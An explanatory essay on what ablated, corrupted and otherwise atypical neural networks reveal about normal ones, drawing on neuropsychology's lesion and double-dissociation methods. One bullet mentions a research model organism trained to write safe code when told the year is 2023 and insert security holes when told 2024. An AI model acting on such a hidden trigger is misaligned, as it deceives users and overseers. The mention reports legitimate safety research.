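# What Broken and Atypical AI Models Reveal About Normal Ones

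## What does it mean to learn about a normal model from a broken one?

Researchers often investigate how neural networks work by studying ones that work badly. They switch off parts of a network, corrupt its weights, interfere with its training or collect inputs it fails on, and use the resulting faults to draw conclusions about ordinary networks. The reasoning comes from neuropsychology, the study of the mind through brain damage. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had understood speech but could say only "tan". He found damage in the left frontal lobe and argued that this area is responsible for producing speech.

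A hundred years later the psychologist Richard Gregory used a radio to explain how such an argument can go wrong. Removing a resistor from a working radio may make it howl, but the resistor's job is to limit current, not to suppress howls. The other parts produce the howl when the current is wrong, and removing any one of several resistors far apart in the set may cause it. Gregory had in mind physiologists who damaged a region of the brain, saw new abnormal activity, and named the region a "suppressor". The effect they observed was real, but they were wrong to infer the region's job from the symptom alone. That inference is safe only for someone who already has some idea of the circuit.

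### The parts of a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or word fragment) with the real one, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. When training ends, the weights stop changing.

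Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every position in the text the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Layers contain two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions. One well-known type, the induction head, looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. Feed-forward layers consist of many small units called neurons and transform the information at each position separately. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare the stream to an addressable memory, in which each head reads and writes only a small portion. Because every component adds its output to what is already there, the stream at the last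 layer is a plain sum:

final stream = starting value + what each attention head added + what each feed-forward layer added

The model turns this sum into a probability for every possible next token.

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. A seed is the random number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. Two training runs with the same code and text but different seeds produce different weights, even when their test scores are almost the same.

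### Five kinds of atypical model

The models that researchers treat as broken or abnormal have little in common beyond that label, and they support different conclusions.

- Some are finished models with parts switched off. The researcher replaces a component's weights or output with an uninformative value, an operation called ablation, and records what fails. Silencing the induction heads of a small model, to see whether it can still continue a repeated sequence, is a typical experiment.
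- Others are corrupted checkpoints, in which the stored weights themselves have changed. A hardware fault that flips one bit can be enough: in the standard 32-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into roughly 3.4 × 10³⁶.
- In a third group the training went wrong, by accident or by design. If a developer sets the size of the weight adjustments too high, for instance, the model's error may climb partway through the run and never come back down.
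- Ordinary models can also malfunction on odd inputs. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user, and answered with unrelated words.
- Finally, researchers train models to have a fault so that they can study it, and call the result a model organism. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2024 that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024.

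Neurologists distinguish acquired damage, which occurs after a system has developed, such as a stroke at sixty, from developmental damage, which is present while the system is still learning, such as an inherited condition that affects reading from childhood. Ablated models and corrupted checkpoints are acquired cases, and disturbed training runs are developmental ones. In developmental cases, all the other parts adapted to the damage as they learned, so the result may not be a normal system with one part missing.

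The last two groups fit less well. A model that fails on an odd string isn't damaged. The same weights produce fluent text elsewhere, so the fault is part of the normal model. A model organism is usually made from a finished model, so its fault appears late, as it does with a stroke. But the fault is learned, and the further training that produces it can alter any weight in the network.

### From deficit to function

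Researchers can read every number inside a network as it runs, but they still need to break parts of it because the readings show what information is present without showing whether the network uses it. Millière and Buckner offer the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. To find out what a part contributes, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of causation on which X directly causes Y only if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

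The best-known human case is the patient H.M. In 1953 surgeons treated his epilepsy by removing parts of both medial temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, and afterwards he could form almost no new memories of events. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied him, and the case led researchers to conclude that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring new memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* presents the case as a model of how researchers infer function from dysfunction. When a patient with a damaged region fails at one kind of task but manages others, they infer that the region supplies something the task needs in an undamaged brain. They observe the damage and the deficit, but the conclusion also covers H.M.'s brain before the operation and everyone else's, which nobody has examined in this way.

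Neuropsychologists have been unusually explicit about what must be true for that last step to work. Fischer-Baum and Campana's *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* traces the standard list of conditions to Alfonso Caramazza's papers of the 1980s. For neural networks, the list reduces to three conditions: the damage is confined to its target, the rest of the system works as before, and the normal systems being compared share the same organisation.

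Damage is hard to confine to one function in a brain, where a stroke follows the blood supply rather than the borders between functions. In a network, researchers can choose exactly which numbers to change, but this doesn't let them isolate a function. A single neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts, and each concept is spread over many neurons. Silencing a neuron to remove one concept therefore also removes part of several others. Millière and Buckner count this among the main reasons why ablation alone seldom reveals what a component represents.

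Researchers call the condition that the rest works as before "transparency" or "subtractivity"; we will call it "subtraction". The psychologist Max Coltheart stated it in terms of psychologists' box-and-arrow diagrams of the mind, saying that damage can delete or impair boxes and arrows but cannot add new ones. The usual objection is that brains reorganise after injury. For example, when a stroke destroys the part of the left hemisphere that skilled readers rely on, scans often show unusual activity in the matching area on the right during reading.

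Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that this activity has several possible explanations, most of them compatible with the assumption. The right hemisphere may always have had a weak reading pathway, which the patient now has to use. Or the original function may have moved to the right hemisphere without changing in kind. The activity could even interfere with language. In one experiment, magnetic disruption of right-hemisphere areas improved the speech of patients with aphasia (language loss after brain damage). In other patients the activity seems to have helped, because they lost their recovered abilities when a second stroke hit the undamaged side. None of this shows that injury creates a new cognitive system, which it would have to show to refute subtraction.

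The reply is a good reason to think the scans don't refute subtraction, but it doesn't confirm subtraction, since by the same argument the scans could not have revealed a new system if there was one. Defenders of subtraction mostly point out that conclusions drawn from patients have often agreed with other evidence. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory*, a study of a patient known as JB with a selective loss of short-term memory for speech sounds, concludes that subtraction works in that domain, and leaves open whether it works for meaning or for planning. If a function can move after injury, locating it is also harder, because a patient's recovery will make the damaged region look less important than it was.

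The assumption applies almost literally to a transformer, because deleting one attention head removes one term from the sum that forms the residual stream. The remaining weights don't change and the model doesn't learn afterwards, so nothing comparable to months of recovery can occur. However, later components read the stream that the missing head would have written to, so they may produce different outputs for the same sentence even though their weights are unchanged.

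The requirement of a shared organisation is called universality. Without it, a finding about H.M. would apply only to H.M. *Against cortical reorganisation* describes all of neuroscience as relying on the similarity of brains within a species, with individual differences as small variations on a common plan. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* objects to how neuropsychologists have used this idea. When only one or two patients ever show a particular clean deficit, researchers tend to assume that the lesion happened to remove a single component that everyone has. But the patient may have had an unusual brain before the lesion, and the rarity of the deficit alone cannot settle which explanation is right. With neural networks, researchers can test this by training the same design again from another seed and looking for the same component.

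### Necessary, sufficient, and neither

Gregory's radio meets all three conditions. The damage is confined to one resistor, the other parts are unchanged, and every set from the same factory follows the same diagram. Yet the claim that the resistor suppresses howling is still false. So even when all three conditions hold, what goes wrong without a part supports the conclusion that the part was necessary, but does not show what its function was.

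Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, credit lesion studies with finding the regions a function requires, whereas brain imaging finds regions that are merely involved. Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, distinguishes the claim that a region is necessary for a behaviour from the claim that it is critical for a particular mental process. Damage can establish the first, but the second requires a further inference. For example, a radio needs its power cord to make any sound, but the cord doesn't explain why the radio makes one sound rather than another.

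A part is sufficient for a result if supplying it is enough to produce that result. Even in a simple circuit, a part can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose a behaviour requires both component A and component B. Ablating either one abolishes the behaviour, so each is necessary, but neither is sufficient. If instead either A or B alone is enough, each is sufficient, and ablating just one changes nothing. A researcher who relied on single ablations would then wrongly conclude that neither component contributes to the behaviour. This happens in practice. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studies language models that partly compensate for ablations as they run, and it warns against taking a weak effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

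Testing for sufficiency requires a different experiment, usually activation patching. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with capital cities. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its internal activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which normally yields "Berlin". The researcher then repeats the Germany run, replacing one component's activation with the stored one from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer, given everything else in the network. That is a large qualification, since putting the resistor back is also enough to silence the radio only when the rest of the radio is in place.

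*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a mathematical framework for such experiments and shows how little an ablation by itself assumes about the mechanism. The framework needs only three variables to describe an ablation formally: the input, the output, and a switch that is on or off. That description doesn't specify what the component computes. An account of the component's function has to add what it receives, what it computes from that, and which other parts use the result.

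### What a network allows that a patient does not

Lesion studies in people are at best natural experiments. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls them quasi-experimental because researchers cannot rule out the influence of problems that existed before the lesion, such as unnoticed small strokes. H.M. had severe epilepsy for years before his operation, and researchers cannot test how he would have performed without the surgery.

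Researchers can save an intact copy of a neural network as a file and run the same sentence through the model with and without one attention head. If the random choice of words is turned off, any difference beyond rounding error is due to the ablation. Reloading the weights undoes the damage completely, and the experiment is easy to repeat. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, so a full survey takes 144 single ablations, and another 10,296 cover every pair. Ablating pairs matters because it reveals cases where either of two components is enough on its own. Since the damaged model and its control are the same model, a claim about that model needs no assumption of universality unless someone extends it to other models.

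Researchers can also lesion a network by removing a kind of information instead of a component. One method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a simple classifier to detect some property from the model's activations, such as whether a word lies inside a relative clause. Researchers remove the direction the classifier relied on, train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until classifiers of that kind can no longer detect the property. If the model then makes more mistakes, it was using the information. Millière and Buckner describe a refinement that Ravfogel and colleagues applied to BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They reversed the information instead of deleting it, so that the activations wrongly marked a word as inside or outside the clause, and measured whether the model chose the wrong form of the verb. This tests a specific prediction about the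 error that should follow, whereas deletion can only show that the information was needed.

The quality of the control depends on the kind of atypical model. For ablations and corrupted checkpoints, it is perfect. For a model that fails on an odd input, the control is the same model on an ordinary input, but the two inputs may differ in more ways than the researcher intended. The natural control for a model organism is the model its makers started from, although the extra training may have changed every weight slightly. For disturbed training, the best control is a second run with the same seed and data, identical up to the disturbance. The two runs drift apart afterward, and some of the difference between the finished models will come from that drift.

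## What does a double dissociation show?

When a patient with brain damage fails one task but manages another, the damaged part may serve the failed task specifically, or the failed task may simply be harder. To decide between these explanations, neuropsychologists look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. They call such a pair a double dissociation, and for decades they treated it as their best evidence that the mind has separate parts for separate jobs.

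Broca's patient was half of such a pair, since he understood speech but could hardly produce any. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently and understood little of what they heard. Their damage was in the left temporal lobe, further back than the area Broca had identified. If speaking were merely harder than understanding, nobody should lose understanding and keep fluent speech. The two abilities did not separate completely, though, because the fluent speech of Wernicke's patients was jumbled.

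### How the argument became a method

The modern definition grew out of an argument about rats, which the philosopher Martin Davies reconstructs in *Double Dissociation* (2010). In 1930 the American psychologist Karl Lashley reported that destroying a rat's visual cortex abolished its learned ability to tell bright from dark, and that damage elsewhere did not. The same lesion wiped out the rat's memory of a maze, but so did a lesion of equal size anywhere else in the cortex. Rats that lost more than 15 per cent of the cortex performed much worse in a complex maze, but rats could run a simpler one with as much as half the cortex gone. A researcher who saw only a rat that failed the complex maze and ran the simple one might have concluded that the missing tissue had a special role in complex mazes, when only the amount of missing tissue mattered.

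Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist who studied brain injuries, addressed this problem in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes impaired the ability to tell objects apart by sight but not by touch. Teuber pointed out that sight might just be more vulnerable. To show that the temporal lobes had a specific role in vision, researchers would also need a lesion elsewhere that impaired touch but not sight. Teuber named this combination double dissociation and called it "what is needed for conclusive proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz, another neuropsychologist, objected in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, although he thought the argument valuable in practice.

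Psychologists who cared more about the mind than the brain soon dropped Teuber's requirement that the two lesions be in different places. This approach had an early success in memory research. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. H.M. fitted this model because he could repeat six digits, or five in reverse, but could not store new events. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, a man with a head injury who could recall only the first of two digits but learned pairs of words at a normal rate. When Warrington told Shallice about the case, he replied that it was theoretically impossible. KF and H.M. together form a double dissociation, but KF provided most of the evidence against the accepted model, which allowed for H.M. but ruled out KF. Psychologists moved to models in which information can reach long-term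 memory without passing through the short-term store for speech.

### Two patients and two routes from print to speech

The standard example of a double dissociation comes from reading aloud. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) illustrates it with two patients. KT read all regular words and all non-words (pronounceable strings such as "slint") correctly, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which are not pronounced as their spelling suggests. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words. Neurologists call KT's condition surface dyslexia and WB's phonological dyslexia.

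The dual-route model, which Coltheart did most to develop, explains both patients by giving skilled readers two ways to get from letters to sounds:

- The lexical route looks up the whole word in a mental dictionary and retrieves its pronunciation. It handles "mint" and "pint" equally well but has no entry for "slint".
- The non-lexical route converts letters to sounds by rule. It handles "mint" and "slint" but pronounces "pint" to rhyme with "mint".

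Damage to the lexical route should therefore leave a reader like KT, who sounds out everything and gets irregular words wrong in a predictable way, while damage to the non-lexical route should leave one like WB, who can read familiar words but cannot sound out new ones. Coltheart and colleagues later wrote the model as a computer program and reproduced real patients' scores by changing its settings. They could also disable one route completely while the other worked perfectly, a pattern no patient has shown. Coltheart did not count this against the model, because the model does not cover how the brain lays out the two routes, and whether an injury can destroy one and spare the other depends on that layout.

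The drawback of this defence is that if the model would survive the absence of clean cases, it never strictly predicted them. Davies accepts that a two-module theory is compatible with finding a double dissociation or with never finding one. The dual-route model can still readily explain the cases that do turn up.

Its main rival, the triangle model, explains them differently. In this model, a network connects spelling, sound and meaning, and the direct pathway from spelling to sound learns both regular and irregular words. The pathway through meaning helps with the difficult words, so the direct pathway never has to master all of them. If injury removes that help, the patient misreads the words the direct pathway never mastered, as KT did. On this account, the direct pathway helps read both irregular words and non-words, so the brain has no separate module for each.

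Coltheart objected that some patients have badly impaired knowledge of word meanings and still read irregular words normally. The model's supporters replied that, even before injury, people differ in how much their direct pathway depends on meaning. Coltheart called this reply circular, and his complaint is reasonable because nobody measured those pathways before the patients were injured.

### How one resource can produce two opposite patients

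KT's case alone would have been weak evidence for two routes. Irregular words might just be harder to read than non-words, and mild damage to a single reading system would then affect them first. Shallice gave the example of a patient who reads common words but not rare ones, which nobody would take as evidence of a separate system for rare words.

A second patient with the opposite difficulty may rule out this explanation, because one task cannot be both harder and easier than the other, but that depends on what "opposite" means. In a weak double dissociation, patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does the reverse. A strong crossover double dissociation also requires A to do better than B on task 1 and B to do better than A on task 2. In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice showed that a single system can produce a weak double dissociation,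 and he called such a result a resource artefact.

A worked case shows how. Suppose that both tasks draw on one shared resource, such as the healthy neurons in a single region, and let r be the fraction that survives the damage. The scores depend on r as follows:

score on task 1 = 100r

score on task 2 = 100r² / (r² + (1 − r)²)

Performance on task 1 falls in step with the damage. Performance on task 2 holds up well at first and then collapses.

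| | Resource left (r) | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.3 | 30 | 16 |
| Patient B | 0.7 | 70 | 84 |
| Healthy person | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |

Patients A and B differ only in how much of a single resource they have lost. Yet patient A is about twice as good at task 1 as at task 2, and patient B is clearly better at task 2. A researcher who compared each patient's two scores would see opposite deficits and might propose two modules.

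Comparing the patients with each other exposes the artefact, since B beats A on both tasks. If two tasks depend on one resource and more of it never hurts, the patient with more of it must do at least as well on both, so a strong crossover, in which each patient beats the other on one task, is impossible. KT and WB seem to show such a crossover. KT reads non-words perfectly and WB can't read any, but WB probably reads far more irregular words than KT, who gets 47% of them right. The irregular-word comparison is uncertain because WB's 90% is a score for real words in general, so it assumes that WB did not do much worse on irregular words than on the rest.

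### How much separation follows from a crossover?

A strong crossover rules out a single shared resource, but it does not show that each task has its own module. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use the same two modules. Two patients can still show a crossover if partial damage to one module severely impairs task 1 and partial damage to the other severely impairs task 2. Shallice gave an example with no modules. One patient might have a blind spot 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another a blind spot at 15 degrees. Each patient can see at the spot where the other is blind, but both blind spots are gaps in one continuous map of the visual field.

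In 1988, the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a more demanding test. The argument against a single resource assumed that more of it never makes performance worse. Their test allows performance on a task to get worse as the resource grows, as long as each score moves in only one direction. It looks for a pattern called a reversed association, which needs at least three cases. Both scores must rise between one pair of cases, and one score must rise while the other falls between another pair. Patients A and B above meet the first requirement, because B scores higher on both tasks. Suppose a patient C scores 80 on task 1 and 40 on task 2. From B to C, task 1 improves and task 2 gets worse. No single resource can explain all three patients' scores, because the two scores would then have to move together throughout or in opposite directions throughout.

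Dunn and Kirsner concluded that a reversed association reveals processes that work independently of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence* (2003), agreed that it reveals more than one process but showed with a counter-example that the processes need not be independent. Suppose one process has strength p and a second has strength −p², so that the first determines the second completely. If the score on task 1 is their sum, p − p², plus a constant, it rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on task 2 always rises with p, both scores rise at first, and then task 1's falls while task 2's keeps rising, which is a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij also found that when every relationship runs in the same direction, so that more of anything always helps, an ordinary crossover is enough to reject a single process. Researchers need to test for a reversed association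 only when they are unwilling to assume this.

None of these tests measures how much two tasks have in common. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines two mechanisms that overlap almost completely, except for one tiny component specific to each task. Damaging each component separately produces an extreme double dissociation. He compares this to one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Somebody who knew nothing about anatomy might infer that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. They would be right that something differs between the two foods, but badly wrong about the separate systems.

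Another of Chater's examples is more damaging, because in it the healthy system uses the same parts for both tasks. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it, while someone who injures a leg can write from a chair but can't reach the branches. The double dissociation arises entirely from what each person can substitute after the injury, so a theorist would be wrong to infer from it that the healthy body uses different parts for the two tasks. The example is consistent with the assumption of subtraction, since neither person has gained a new part.

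Van Orden and colleagues objected to how researchers choose their patients. Patients seldom have only one deficit. When a case doesn't fit, supporters of a modular theory can say that the patient had additional damage and look for a purer case. Rival theories disagree about what a pure case would be, so the list of reasons for excluding patients keeps growing, and new exceptions lead researchers to propose more modules. The objection applies to the reading patients too. Bullinaria presents KT as an extreme case of surface dyslexia, and most of the evidence about reading comes from patients whose scores are less tidy. KT's scores are still real, but a theory fitted to the extremes should also account for the patients in between.

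### Davies's reply: the best explanation, not a proof

Davies thinks most of these critics refute a claim nobody needed to make, that a double dissociation entails the theory that explains it. No evidence in science does that. He points to titles such as Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003) and notes that nobody writes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much". He says neuropsychologists have always reasoned by inference to the best explanation, listing the theories that could account for a finding, then judging which is most probable and which explains the most. Until network models supplied alternatives, box-and-arrow diagrams were the only theories available, so a double dissociation had just one serious explanation and choosing it looked like deduction.

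He expresses the role of the evidence with Bayes' theorem. Let T₂ be a theory with two routes, T₁ a theory with one, and DD the observed double dissociation:

P(T₂ given DD) / P(T₁ given DD) = [P(DD given T₂) / P(DD given T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last ratio is the odds of two routes against one before the finding, and the ratio before it measures how much the double dissociation should change those odds. Suppose the finding is ten times as likely with two routes as with one, but earlier evidence made a single route twenty times as probable. The new odds are 10 × 1/20, or one to two. The double dissociation has raised the odds of two routes tenfold, but a single route is still more probable.

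This account of what a double dissociation can support is convincing, but it is a little generous as history. Teuber did write of conclusive proof, and Shallice complained in 1988 that colleagues had begun to treat explanations based on separate subsystems as if they had almost the force of logic. The formula also requires the probability of seeing such a pair of patients if there were only one system. Neuropsychologists rarely have this number, but researchers can estimate it by repeatedly damaging simulated networks.

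Davies would also bring back the requirement that Teuber's successors dropped. Coltheart holds that no fact about brain activity can confirm or refute a theory of how the mind processes information, because such theories imply nothing about location. Davies replies that they imply nothing about patients' behaviour either until somebody adds assumptions linking theory to behaviour. With such assumptions, finding that two patients' lesions lie in different places can strengthen the case for two systems.

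### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Location is hard to use when lesions in many different places cause the same symptom. Amnesia, for instance, can follow damage outside the hippocampus, as *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) notes. Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping in 2015 to deal with such cases. They proposed that the scattered lesions all disrupt one network, and that researchers could find it in three steps:

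1. Mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain.
2. Look up which other regions normally rise and fall in activity together with the lesioned spot, using scans of about 1,000 healthy people.
3. Average the resulting maps over all patients with the symptom.

The method uses only the positions of the patients' lesions and takes all its information about connections from the same healthy brains, whatever the disorder. By early 2026, more than 200 studies had used it and at least seven clinical trials relied on its maps, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* (2026).

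The neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel became suspicious in December 2024, when he noticed that the published network for psychosis looked like those for addiction and depression. *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, January 2026) gave a mathematical explanation. The healthy scans yield a table with one row for each brain region, listing its correlation with every other region. Mapping a disorder amounts to adding up the rows for the regions where the lesions fall. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the total approaches the sum of all the rows, which is highest for hubs, the regions that correlate with much of the rest of the brain.

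For example, suppose ten regions each correlate 0.6 with a hub and 0.1 with one another. One disorder follows lesions in regions 1 to 5, and another follows lesions in regions 6 to 10. The disorders share no lesion sites, and neither involves a lesion in the hub. Yet both maps peak at the hub, where the correlations with the lesioned regions total 3.0. The total is 1.4 for each lesioned region (1 for its correlation with itself and 0.1 for each of the other four) and 0.5 for each remaining region.

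The effect was large in real data. Published maps for addiction, migraine, stuttering and a disturbed sense of agency correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.89. For several disorders, shuffling the lesions around the brain produced maps that correlated with the originals at 0.73 to 0.95. Van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 published maps and found that 78 significantly resembled the plain sum of the table. They also found that nine general features of the healthy connectome (the full set of connections) explained an average of 93% of the variation within a map. This is limited evidence that the maps are alike, because two disorders could combine the same features in different proportions. The maps were also far from identical, with an average correlation of only 0.40 in absolute value across all 102. The comparison with random lesions is harder to dispute. Even by a lenient standard,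 70 of the 78 maps with available lesion data did not stand out from maps built from random lesions.

The method's users replied that they already knew of the overlap and corrected for it. Askham (2026), in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their own data and found maps that were specific to particular disorders. They said the critics had left out specificity testing, in which researchers compare the lesions behind one symptom with lesions behind others. For example, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* (2026) compares lesions linked to aggression with 716 lesions from 22 other syndromes. Such comparisons are close to what Teuber asked for. A map made from one disorder, like a single dissociation, cannot separate what the disorder involves from what almost any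 damage would involve. Fox conceded that he and his colleagues had never published a clear guide to the procedure.

Van den Heuvel disagrees that extra testing solves the problem. A large mixture of lesions from other disorders produces roughly the hub map, so the specificity test compares a disorder with the hubs, whereas earlier steps compared it with zero. In simulations by van den Heuvel and colleagues, sets of lesions with only slight overlap passed the usual combination of tests 64% of the time. Passing may therefore show only that the lesions lie near one another.

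Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that the usual procedure produces false positives at hubs, and tried to fix the method. Their replacement moves each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and keeps only regions where the real map exceeds the random ones. Maps for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering survived. Nothing survived for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten disorders, or for artificial lesions. A sound test should find nothing in the last two cases. They also compared patients who were unaware of their paralysis with patients who were unaware of their blindness. After they removed what the two maps shared, mainly motor areas remained for the paralysed patients and visual areas for the blind ones.

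These results make it hard to maintain that the maps never contain information about a disorder, but they are less helpful for deciding whether the mapped network causes the symptom. Lesions that impair vision tend to lie in the visual system, whose regions are active together, so a map of visual areas would appear even if only the lesioned spot mattered. In *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, Hirabayashi (2026) accepts the method as a source of candidate circuits but holds that correlations cannot identify which part of a circuit produces a symptom, or whether treatment should stimulate or suppress it. Hirabayashi proposes intervening on the candidate circuits in animals before testing them as targets in patients.

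## Can a network without modules produce a double dissociation?

Neuropsychologists can seldom check whether they are right to infer separate modules from a double dissociation, because nobody knows independently how the brain divides its work. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested this inference on artificial systems whose wiring they know in full. They damage a system many times and ask whether a neuropsychologist would infer its actual structure from the resulting deficits. Several systems without modules have produced double dissociations, and much of the later dispute has been about how unusual those systems were.

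### One lesion, two kinds of reading error

The best-known simulations concern deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and nearly all also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". One patient read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) point out that a box-and-arrow theory can assign each kind of error to damage in a different place, but this leaves open why almost every patient makes both. One answer was that the places happen to lie close together in the brain, so the same injury tends to hit both.

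In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice offered an explanation that needs only one lesion. They trained a network to turn the spellings of 40 short words into meanings, each coded as a pattern over 68 features. Activity circulated in the network until it settled into a stable pattern, called an attractor. Every attractor has a basin, the set of starting patterns that lead the network to it.

"Cat" and "cot" look alike, so their spellings tend to produce similar starting patterns, although their meanings are unrelated. The intact network gets both words right as long as each starting pattern falls inside the correct basin. Damage shifts the borders between basins, so the starting pattern for "cat" may fall inside the basin for "cot", which causes a visual error, or inside the basin for a word with a related meaning, which causes a semantic error.

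Hinton and Shallice damaged their network at various places by removing units, removing connections or adding noise to the weights. Plaut and Shallice (1991), in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, report that visual errors were more common after damage near the input and semantic errors after damage near the output, but damage at almost every site produced both. The two kinds of error therefore didn't require two separate faults in this network. A single fault that produces both doesn't explain every patient, since Plaut and Shallice mention three who made semantic errors in reading aloud and few or no visual ones.

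### Concrete and abstract words

Patients with deep dyslexia usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. In 1991 the only known exception was CAV, who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. He could read "applause" and "inferior" but not "milk" or "tree". Each patient did better on the type of word the other found harder, and such a strong crossover can't arise simply because one type of word needs more processing resources. By the usual reasoning, the brain should have separate components for concrete and abstract words.

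Plaut and Shallice built a network that reads aloud by way of meaning and has no such components. It has 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with 10 intermediate units between letters and meaning and another 10 between meaning and sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and pull a rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. Another 10 do the same for sounds. The network learned 40 words in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact" or "flan" and "plan", with one concrete and one abstract word in each pair. Concrete words had 18.2 features of meaning on average and abstract words had 4.7, reflecting evidence that people can say more about the things concrete words refer to.

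When Plaut and Shallice cut connections between the letters and the first intermediate layer, the network lost mainly abstract words. When they cut connections to the clean-up units for meaning, it lost mainly concrete words, at least when the damage was severe. A concrete word has many features that support one another, so the clean-up units can restore its meaning even when the signal from the letters is poor. Damage to those units removes this help. An abstract word has few features, so it depends more on a good signal from the letters and is harmed more when the input connections are cut.

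Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined this result and concluded that the specialisation behind it is "not transparently related" to the network's structure. Cutting connections in two places had produced the pattern seen in CAV and PW, yet neither place handled only concrete or only abstract words.

### When single units act as modules

Earlier demonstrations had been easier to dismiss. In 1978 Charles Wood trained a tiny network to remember two patterns that differed at only two units. Removing one of these units impaired memory for the first pattern, and removing the other impaired memory for the second. Shallice objected that no single neuron in a brain is likely to matter so much. He wanted to see a double dissociation in a "properly distributed" network, one where each unit has little influence on the output.

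*Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) shows that damaging a small network can produce a misleading double dissociation. The network had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units (units between input and output) and 8 outputs. It had to copy a string of eight binary digits, except that when the first four digits were all 1 or all 0, it had to flip the last three. The rule covered 224 strings and the exception 32. Removing one hidden unit caused errors on 0.9% of the rule strings and 50% of the exceptions. Removing another caused errors on 50% of the rule strings and 25% of the exceptions. Single units had these large effects even though the network had twice as many hidden units as the task required. Bullinaria and Chater could not identify any function that the crucial units performed on their own, although the pattern of errors resembles damage to separate rule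 and exception modules.

Bullinaria uses a measure called the contribution ratio to tell when a network is large enough to avoid this problem. Each hidden unit contributes to an output unit an amount equal to its activity times the weight of the connection between them. The output unit adds these amounts up and switches on if the total is high enough. For hidden unit *j*, the ratio is:

C = contribution of unit *j* / total of all contributions to that output

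Suppose the total is 3, a clear "on". If it consists of +6, −5 and +2, the ratio of the first contribution to the total is 2, and losing that contribution leaves −3, which flips the output to "off". If the total consists of sixty contributions of 0.05, each has a ratio of 1/60, and losing one leaves 2.95, so the output stays "on". Bullinaria compared 10,000 contributions in networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned the same task. With 100 hidden units, very few ratios exceeded 1, but with 30, many contributions were much larger than their total. He concludes that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its behaviour after damage is reliable.

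As the networks got larger, the double dissociations gave way to single ones, in which damage always affected irregular items more than regular ones. This happens because regular words reinforce one another during training. In Bullinaria's reading model, extra training on "dint" improved performance on "tint", extra training on "pint" made it worse, and extra training on "comb" made little difference. The network therefore learns regular words sooner, and their totals end up further from the point at which the output would change. Damage shrinks all the totals together, so the irregular words cross that point first.

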